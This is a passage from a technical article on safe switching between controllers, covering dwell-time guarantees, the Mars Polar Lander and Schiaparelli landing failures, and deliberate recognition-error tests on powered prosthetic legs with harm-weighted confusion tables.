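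The second example, a simulated bicycle whose steering torque must stay within a limit, is much more favourable. The required dwell time is only 27 milliseconds, while the disturbances recur every 0.2 to 1 second. The preferred controller acted 71% to 82% of the time, which was over 99% of the time it was safe to use, and Kloos and Majumdar detected no safety violations. Waiting in the fallback therefore takes little time away from the preferred controller when disturbances are far apart compared with the dwell time, but a great deal when they are not.

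Their guarantee covers one system with two stabilising controllers. It does not apply when the regime changes and makes one of them destabilising.

### Falling back after a diagnosis

*AURORA* combines all three responses to uncertainty. It controls large systems through a simplified model, and when performance drops it checks for three possible causes: the model no longer covers the system's motion, the model's parameters have drifted, or the controller itself is inadequate. It treats the controller as the likely cause if the model's relative prediction error is below 5%, and the model as the likely cause if the error is above 15%. Between those thresholds, it makes no diagnosis and keeps the present controller. If the uncertainty lasts for more than five monitoring windows, it starts a complete reassessment.

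It also accepts a diagnosis only if its signs persist for two or three windows. In 150 trials with faults injected into five simulated systems, the diagnosis was right 91% of the time. Parameter drift was the hardest cause to identify, at 84%. In most errors, drift was mistaken for a model that no longer covered the motion, and the paper reports that a second round of diagnosis tended to correct these errors.

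This design keeps the old controller running while a language model redesigns it outside the control loop, which takes 3 to 12 minutes with the best-performing model. If the estimated growth factor per step exceeds 1.02 in two consecutive windows, the system instead returns to the most recent stable controller. A new window starts every ten steps, so this confirmation takes at least ten steps. At ten steps a second, that one-second delay would be far too long for the reversible system.

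The most recent stable controller may also have been stable only in an earlier regime. The stability theorem doesn't cover this case, or a diagnosis that leads to a destabilising controller, because it applies to linear models and assumes that every controller the software installs is stabilising.

*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* uses a fallback because the learned controller may not be stabilising, rather than because the regime is uncertain. The dynamics of every regime are initially unknown, but the supervisor starts with a fairly accurate estimate of them and one stabilising fallback for each regime. It uses a regime's fallback until it has collected enough data there to certify that the learned controller is stabilising.

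The same data determine the dwell time. In a system that evolves in steps, the required stay is

(ln ρ + ln χ − ln α) / (−ln(1 − η)),

where η is the guaranteed share by which the current Lyapunov function falls at each step. The numbers ρ and χ measure how unevenly the Lyapunov functions of the current and next regimes weight different directions of the state. The designer chooses α, the factor by which the expected squared state must shrink between switches, apart from a term for noise. With ρ = 2, χ = 3, α = 0.5 and η = 0.2, the stay is 12 steps. If a lack of data means that the supervisor can guarantee only η = 0.1, the stay doubles to 24 steps. Uncertainty about the model thus leads automatically to slower switching.

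The paper proves that this limit on growth holds with high probability, and that the extra cost of not knowing the dynamics grows roughly as the number of switches to the power 3/4, so the extra cost per switch shrinks towards zero. However, if a fixed share of the switches lead to regimes with an inherently higher control cost, the bound on the extra cost per switch no longer shrinks.

The supervisor in this theorem is given the next regime and chooses when to enter it, so it never has to recognise anything. If that information were wrong, it would apply a fallback designed for a different regime.

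An engineer should therefore give the fallback its own row of losses instead of assuming that its loss is always 10. If its loss is 200 in one regime with a 10% probability and 10 in all others, its expected loss is 29. A specialised controller that is right 85% of the time, with an expected loss of about 16, is then the better choice.

### Confirming a switch that cannot be undone

Limiting the share of time spent under the wrong controller is enough only if the right controller can repair the damage afterwards. A spacecraft that releases its parachute or shuts down its landing engines too early cannot recover, so the average error rate is the wrong measure for these decisions. Even a touchdown sensor that gives only one false reading in 10,000 will give one about every 100 seconds if the computer reads it 100 times a second.

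If a controller requires two consecutive readings before switching, a false confirmation occurs only about once in twelve days when errors are independent, but about every 200 seconds when half of all false readings are followed by another. Confirmation is therefore much more useful when it comes from a different sensor or physical principle, since a second reading from the same sensor may repeat the error.

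The cost rule also changes. If acting wrongly costs *W*, and waiting for one more reading costs *D* when the action is in fact due, the supervisor should act only if

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

When a wrong action does 10,000 times as much harm as a short delay, the confidence threshold for acting is 99.99%. As a deadline approaches, the harm from delay, *D*, rises and the threshold falls. A landing computer can't wait indefinitely, because failing to act will also destroy the spacecraft.

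### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander during its landing in December 1999, most likely because of a false touchdown signal. Each leg had a sensor to detect contact with the ground, and tests showed that the jolt of the legs unfolding, while the lander was still on its parachute, could trigger it. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the software accepted the signal if it lasted for two consecutive readings. The jolt could easily last that long, so the second reading added almost no evidence that the lander had touched down.

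JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) explains that the software was supposed to ignore the touchdown sensors until the lander was 40 metres above the ground, but it stored an earlier signal from them. When the software began to use the touchdown signal at 40 metres, it read the stored one and would have shut down the engines. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* puts the resulting impact speed at about 50 miles an hour (22 metres a second).

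The simplest check would have been to clear the stored signal at 40 metres and require a new one. A check against the laws of motion would also have exposed the error. The lander was descending at about 13 metres a second at that height, so even in free fall it would have needed 2.3 seconds to reach the ground. Any touchdown signal in the first two seconds had to be false. This second check would not have been enough alone, because a stored signal would have remained after the two seconds.

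This is only the probable cause, because the lander sent no data during its descent that could confirm it. The inquiry also considered other causes plausible, including a loss of control and a landing site too rough for the lander's design.

### Schiaparelli

The European lander Schiaparelli transmitted during its descent on 19 October 2016, so investigators could reconstruct its failure in detail. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) summarises the findings of the inquiry board that Tolker-Nielsen chaired for the European Space Agency (ESA).

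When the parachute opened, the capsule swung so fast that its rotation sensor reached the top of its range and raised a warning flag. The flag stayed up much longer than the designers had expected. While it was up, the software calculated the capsule's orientation as if it were turning at the maximum rate in one direction, when it was swinging back and forth. By the end, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the computer treated the capsule as nearly upside down.

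The error did no harm until the radar came on. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the capsule's axis, and the software multiplied it by the cosine of the estimated tilt to get the altitude. The estimated tilt was 165 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.97, so the software converted a real height of 3.7 kilometres into an altitude of roughly 3.6 kilometres below ground.

The software detected a mismatch between the radar and the motion sensors that lasted more than five seconds. But the designers had considered only radar faults and had reasoned that landing was impossible without the radar, so after the time limit the software used the radar data anyway, still combined with the wrong orientation.

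The negative altitude then met every condition for the next steps. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the capsule released its parachute and fired its thrusters, but shut them down after 3 seconds instead of the planned 30. It also activated the equipment meant for use on the ground. These steps all relied on the same false altitude, so none of them confirmed the one before. The capsule fell for another 34 seconds and hit the surface at about 150 metres a second.

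The easiest check would have been whether the estimated altitude was negative, because a descending capsule cannot be below ground. Tolker-Nielsen lists several others. The altitude could not have changed from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second. The radar was receiving echoes from the surface, which would have been impossible if the capsule had been nearly upside down. A comparison with the planned timeline would also have revealed a problem, since the parachute came off roughly 45 seconds early.

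Rejecting the altitude would not have been enough to land the capsule, because the software had no other mode to fall back on. The board believed that a fallback mode was possible with the capsule's existing equipment, for example by using the radar to work out the orientation. While the parachute was attached, the software could have calculated a good altitude by assuming that the capsule was hanging straight down. The capsule was swinging by less than 3 degrees, so this assumption would have changed the calculated height by less than 0.2%. Controlling the thrusters after the parachute came off would still have required a better estimate of the orientation, but the software had about 45 seconds to find one.

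## Testing with deliberate recognition errors: powered prosthetic legs

The recognition errors on Mars Polar Lander and Schiaparelli were accidental, and both spacecraft were lost. With powered prosthetic legs, researchers can cause such errors deliberately. They can make a leg use the wrong controller for a fraction of a second, while a harness protects the wearer, and measure the effect on the wearer's balance.

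*Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* (Tucker, Olivier and colleagues, 2015) describes a controller with three levels. The top level is the recogniser, which identifies the current activity, such as level walking or descending stairs. Each activity is a regime. The middle level determines how the joint should behave, and the bottom level drives the motor. The recogniser usually combines mechanical sensors in the leg with electromyography (EMG), which measures the electrical activity of the muscles in the remaining thigh.

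In the powered legs tested below, the middle level makes the knee act like a spring with a damper. The stiffness, damping and rest angle depend on the activity and the phase of the step. If the recogniser chooses the wrong activity, the knee gets the wrong settings, so it may fold under the person's weight or stay too straight to clear a stair.

The person wearing the leg is part of the closed loop and can compensate for some errors, but no reliable equation describes how. Engineers therefore have to measure the table of controllers and regimes for each leg instead of calculating it.

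### Errors during steady walking

NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014) describes an experiment by Fan Zhang, Ming Liu and Helen Huang with five able-bodied people and two people with above-knee amputations. The researchers programmed a powered knee to make four types of recognition error, and varied how long each error lasted and when in the step it happened. They measured the participants' balance and asked how stable they felt.

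Some errors were too minor for the participants to notice, particularly short ones and those that occurred while the leg carried no weight. Xsens, which made the motion sensors for the group's tests with two amputees, shows two examples of errors at heel contact. An error of 100 milliseconds did not affect the body's angular momentum, a measure of how strongly the whole body is rotating, but one of 300 milliseconds caused significant forward rotation. These are individual examples on a vendor's page, so they do not establish how long an error can safely last.

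The effect on balance depended on the phase of the step and on how much the error changed the mechanical work done by the knee. Mechanical work is the knee's torque multiplied by its speed of rotation, added up over time. For example, if the wrong controller applies 10 newton-metres too much torque while the knee turns by 6 degrees, it adds about 1 joule of work, but the same extra torque adds none if the knee isn't moving.

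Zhang, Liu and Huang called the errors that disturb balance *critical errors* and proposed judging recognisers by these.

### Switching too early or too late

Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015), in *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses*, tested how late or early a correct switch can be. They again recruited five able-bodied people and two amputees, who each had at least 10 hours of practice with the leg. The participants walked up and down a ramp, moving onto it from level ground and back off it, which gave four types of transition.

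The researchers divided each stride into five phases. In initial double support, the prosthetic foot has just landed and both feet are on the ground. In single support, the prosthetic leg carries all the weight. In terminal double support, the other foot has landed. In the two swing phases, the prosthetic knee first bends and then straightens in the air. The leg switched controllers at the start of one of these phases, during the stride before or after the prosthetic foot reached the new surface, which gave ten possible timings. Each participant completed three trials for each timing in each of four transitions, or 120 trials in total.

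After each trial, the participant reported feeling stable or unstable. The researchers also calculated the body's forward and backward angular momentum and counted a trial as unstable if this momentum left the range measured in a trial with a well-timed switch.

No one had to stop during any of the 840 transitions, but switching too early or too late disturbed balance. Each type of transition had a safe window of about four phases, generally from terminal double support on the old surface to when the prosthetic foot landed on the new one. A recogniser therefore doesn't have to find one exact moment, but the window lasts well under a second.

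The next table shows the change in knee work, in joules per kilogram of body weight, when the leg switched to the ramp-ascent controller almost a full stride late. The tolerable range for each phase comes from the earlier experiment on steady walking.

| Phase on the ramp before the switch | Able-bodied | Amputees | Within tolerable range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial double support | −0.059 | not calculated | no |
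| Single support | −0.006 | −0.009 | no |
| Terminal double support | −0.059 | −0.049 | yes |
| Swing, knee bending | −0.094 | −0.122 | yes |

For a person of 80 kilograms, losing half a joule in single support was outside the tolerable range, while losing 7.5 joules in swing was within it. A small error can matter in single support because the knee is holding the person up, whereas in swing the knee only has to bring the foot forward clear of the ground. An engineer therefore needs to know the phase as well as the size of the work change to judge whether an error is tolerable.

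Every timing that felt unstable had at least one phase with a work change outside the tolerable range. Zhang and colleagues suggest that engineers could use this criterion to find safe timings without extensive tests on people. They report work changes only for the unstable timings, so the results support using the criterion to find dangerous switches but do not show how often it would reject safe ones.

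Participants reported instability every time their angular momentum left its normal range, and sometimes when it stayed normal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these reports were the more sensitive measure. A test that recorded only body motion would have missed some of the switches that participants disliked or distrusted.

They also suggest that the leg could block switches in phases where switching disturbs balance. This would stop false alarms from causing a switch in those phases, without requiring a better recogniser. It would also delay a correct but late switch until the next permitted phase, so an engineer would have to test the effect of that extra delay.

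The experiments did not include stairs because the prosthetic knee could not bend far enough. Zhang and colleagues expect errors on stairs to be more serious, since a badly timed switch could make someone trip. They cite another study in which switching late on stairs substantially disturbed balance and recovery.

### Accuracy and felt instability

*Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, a 2021 review, gives accuracies of 75% to 99% for recognisers that use EMG. These figures come from different people, legs and activities, so they are not directly comparable. The most common error was confusing ramps with level ground. According to the review, it was unclear how such measures relate to how well amputees walk.

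Liu, Zhang and Huang (2017), in *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition*, measured recognition accuracy and how unstable users felt in the same test. Muscle signals change when electrodes move or the skin becomes damp, so a recogniser trained in the morning may be less accurate in the afternoon. Their adaptive recogniser adds its own high-confidence decisions to its training data and retrains after each trial.

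It measures confidence by entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives each activity. Low entropy means high confidence, and only decisions with an entropy below 0.6 become training data. A decision split 80% to 20% between two activities has an entropy of 0.50 and is used, while one split 70% to 30% has an entropy of 0.61 and is not. Wrong decisions can also be made with high confidence, and these become training data too.

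One amputee walked on level ground, ramps and stairs while the recogniser controlled the leg. He completed ten trials with adaptation and ten without, in a mixed order that he did not know, and pressed a button whenever he felt unstable. Halfway through, he took the socket off and put it back on, and the researchers warmed the room from 19 °C to 23 °C.

Accuracy was 93.5% to 95.2% before the break and fell below 90% just after it. With adaptation, it recovered to 94.3% by the last trial. Without adaptation, it fell further, to 82.4%. The leg missed seven transitions without adaptation and two with it, both in the first trial after the break, before the recogniser had retrained on the changed signals.

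The man pressed the button four times in the trials without adaptation, three times while descending stairs and once while descending a ramp. He never pressed it in the adaptive trials. If disturbances were equally likely in both kinds of trial, all four would fall in the non-adaptive ones about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but could be due to chance.

The recogniser made a decision every 50 milliseconds. At 82.4% accuracy, that is about 210 wrong decisions per minute of walking, yet the man reported instability only four times. Liu and colleagues argue that accuracy alone may therefore not be enough to evaluate a recogniser, and recommend counting critical errors.

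Voß, Koelewijn and Beckerle (2024), however, argue in *Intuitive and versatile bionic legs* that recognition would have to be nearly perfect, because a person takes thousands of steps a day. They would rather avoid separate activity controllers and let the user's muscles control the leg continuously, with help from simulated reflexes. This removes the recogniser but needs constant input from the user, and nobody has yet measured how much mental effort that adds.

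The frequency of critical errors matters in this disagreement. At 3,000 prosthetic steps a day, a recogniser that is right for 99% of steps makes 30 errors. If one error in 100 is critical, the person has a critical error about every three days. That may still be too often, but the rate of critical errors is a much better basis for the decision than the total of 30 errors a day.

### A recogniser for bone-anchored legs

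Ahkami, Kristoffersen and Ortiz-Catalan (2025), in *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration*, tested five people whose prostheses attach to an implant in the thigh bone. This attachment needs no socket, but people with short residual limbs have fewer muscles from which to record EMG. Each participant walked 35 rounds over level ground, stairs and a ramp to train the recogniser, then 15 rounds to test it in real time.

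The average error was 5.7% on recorded data and 11.6% in real time. Individual averages ranged from 1.2% to 23%. The error for one transition can also be much higher than a participant's average. On the recorded data, the fifth participant's error averaged 11.5%, but it was 0.2% for leaving an ascending ramp and 48% for leaving a descending one.

Real-time recognition was often late. Ahkami and colleagues measured the delay from a critical moment, when the foot left the ground or landed, depending on the transition. The recogniser detected the four transitions from level walking to a ramp or stairs an average of 0.8 to 1.1 seconds after that moment. It detected the change from descending stairs to level walking 0.27 seconds before it. The recogniser updated its output only at heel contact and toe-off, so if it missed a change at one event, it could not detect it until the next.

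These delays could be serious in a powered leg. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the latest switch that was safe for everyone entering a ramp came when the prosthetic foot landed on it, roughly half a second after leaving the ground. A switch after 0.8 or 0.9 seconds would probably come when the leg was already carrying weight. But Ahkami and colleagues' participants wore their own passive legs, and the recogniser's decisions appeared only on the researcher's screen, so the experiment measured recognition but not whether the delays would cause harm.

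Ahkami and colleagues also doubt their own transition labels. A researcher pressed a key just before the participant reached a new surface, and the software moved this mark to the next suitable heel contact or toe-off, so a slow reaction could put the mark at the wrong event. They first counted a prediction as correct if it came between two events before the mark and three after. When they widened this range to four before and five after, the error fell for every participant and transition.

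They conclude that misplaced marks caused some of the apparent errors. However, a wider window also accepts predictions that were too early or too late, so the improvement does not show how much of the error came from the marks. Force sensors in the floor at each boundary would record the change of surface without depending on anyone's reaction time.

### Delaying the decision

A decision made at heel contact uses data recorded before the foot was on the new surface. In *Delaying ambulation mode transition decisions improves accuracy of a flexible control system*, Simon, Ingraham and colleagues (2016) found that delaying the decision by 90 milliseconds improved accuracy in a powered knee and ankle used by six amputees.

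Whether the wait is safe depends on the phase. Zhang and colleagues tested switches only at the start of each phase. When people started up a ramp, switching at foot contact was safe, but switching at the start of single support disturbed some of the able-bodied participants. A switch 90 milliseconds after contact would probably fall between these two points, so their results don't show whether it is safe.

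Starting to observe the leg earlier also gains time. The method in *Swing-phase detection of locomotive mode transitions for smooth multi-functional robotic lower-limb prosthesis* (Haque, Islam and colleagues, 2024) starts comparing the leg's movement with stored examples when the foot leaves the ground. At 30% of the stride, before the foot lands, it was 99.08% accurate in distinguishing level walking from steps onto ascending or descending stairs.

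The data came from nine able-bodied people and contained 30,461 strides of level walking but only 4,576 transitions, even after the researchers had created extra transitions from the originals. If the accuracy covers all these strides, always choosing level walking would be 87% accurate, and the 0.92% error rate could mean that up to 7% of transitions were misrecognised. An engineer comparing a later decision with an earlier one therefore needs a separate error rate for transitions.

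### A test for any switching system

The engineer lists every wrong choice the recogniser can make, then imposes each one in every phase. For the leg, the phases are parts of the stride. They could be stages of a manoeuvre and sizes of deviation for an aircraft, or points in the task for a coding agent, as in Ganz and colleagues' forced switches between models.

Five activities with four wrong choices each, five phases and three durations give 300 combinations, or 900 trials if each is repeated three times. At 120 trials a session, each participant would need about eight sessions. Calculation, simulation or the work criterion for a leg can show which combinations to test first. The engineer should still test some combinations that look harmless, in case the prediction is wrong.

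The test should vary how late the recogniser responds to real changes, as well as how long its wrong choices last. It should include errors somewhat longer than the longest in the recogniser's logs. It should also impose a second error before the system has recovered from the first, because errors often cluster.

For each trial, the engineer records the peak deviation and the time until the system returns to its normal range and stays there. Recording has to continue after the error ends because the effect can be delayed. In one of Zhang and colleagues' trials, an amputee's angular momentum left the normal range about 400 milliseconds after the mistimed switch.

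Both measures are necessary because harm does not always grow in proportion to duration. For example, if *x* starts at 0.1, the reversible system with its limited actuator can recover from 0.6 seconds under the wrong controller but not from 0.8 seconds. A single harm score per wrong decision would not show this difference.

*A preliminary study of the efficacy of bimodal versus unimodal stumble recovery* (2026) also judges a powered knee by how people recover, here after being deliberately tripped. Unlike passive knees in earlier studies, the knee did not buckle, but the participants' feet sometimes stayed caught on the obstacle, which a test that recorded only buckling would have missed.

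### Weighting the confusion table by harm

The imposed errors show how harmful each mistake is, and the recogniser's log shows how often it makes that mistake. The expected harm is

*H* = Σ (number of errors of each kind) × (average harm per error of that kind).

The following example is invented. It covers 10,000 steps, and harm is the number of stumbles per 1,000 errors in an imposed-error test.

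| Real activity → chosen controller | Recogniser A: errors | Recogniser B: errors | Stumbles per 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level ground → ramp | 60 | 300 | 1 |
| Ramp → level ground | 40 | 180 | 2 |
| Level ground → stair descent | 20 | 15 | 50 |
| Stair descent → level ground | 80 | 5 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 95% | |
| Expected stumbles | 17.1 | 2.4 | |

Recogniser A makes fewer than half as many errors as Recogniser B but causes about seven times as many stumbles. Nearly all of these stumbles come from using the level-ground controller to descend stairs. Most of Recogniser B's errors are confusions between ramps and level ground, which are relatively harmless.

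A real table should also separate errors by phase and duration, since a single row may contain both harmless and critical errors. It should separate transitions from steady walking as well. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* notes that errors at transitions, such as the top of a staircase, can be especially destabilising, while errors during steady walking are harder for the user to anticipate.

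The harm figures apply only to the device they came from. *Locomotion Mode Recognition with Inertial Signals for Hip Joint Exoskeleton* describes a device that assists the hip without replacing the leg. According to the paper, the device's mechanical design makes a fall from a wrong choice less likely. Using its figures for a prosthetic knee would underestimate the danger.

Imposed errors may also be less harmful than real ones. Testers usually introduce them during normal walking, whereas in real use the recogniser may fail because the person has already slipped or stepped awkwardly. Some trials should therefore combine a wrong choice of controller with a disturbance, within the safe limits of the harness and the participant.

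### Setting the pass mark

The engineer should set the pass criteria before seeing the results, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a definition that lets the design pass, such as a wider window for correct predictions. The criteria need a limit on the peak deviation after any single error, a limit on expected harm, and a definition of when recognition counts as late. In the invented example, a limit of one expected stumble per 10,000 steps would reject both recognisers, even though B is much safer than A.

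The plan also has to state how many trials are enough. If a wrong choice causes no stumble in three independent trials, its true stumble rate could be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, the engineer needs about 300 trials without a stumble. Running that many for every combination on a leg is impractical, so most trials should go to errors that are frequent or potentially severe.

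Retraining the recogniser changes how often each error occurs, so the engineer has to measure the confusion table again. The harm figures remain usable if the leg and its controllers are unchanged and the new errors fall within the phases and durations already tested. If a recogniser keeps retraining during use, as Liu and colleagues' does, its error rates can move away from those measured in testing without anyone changing the software.
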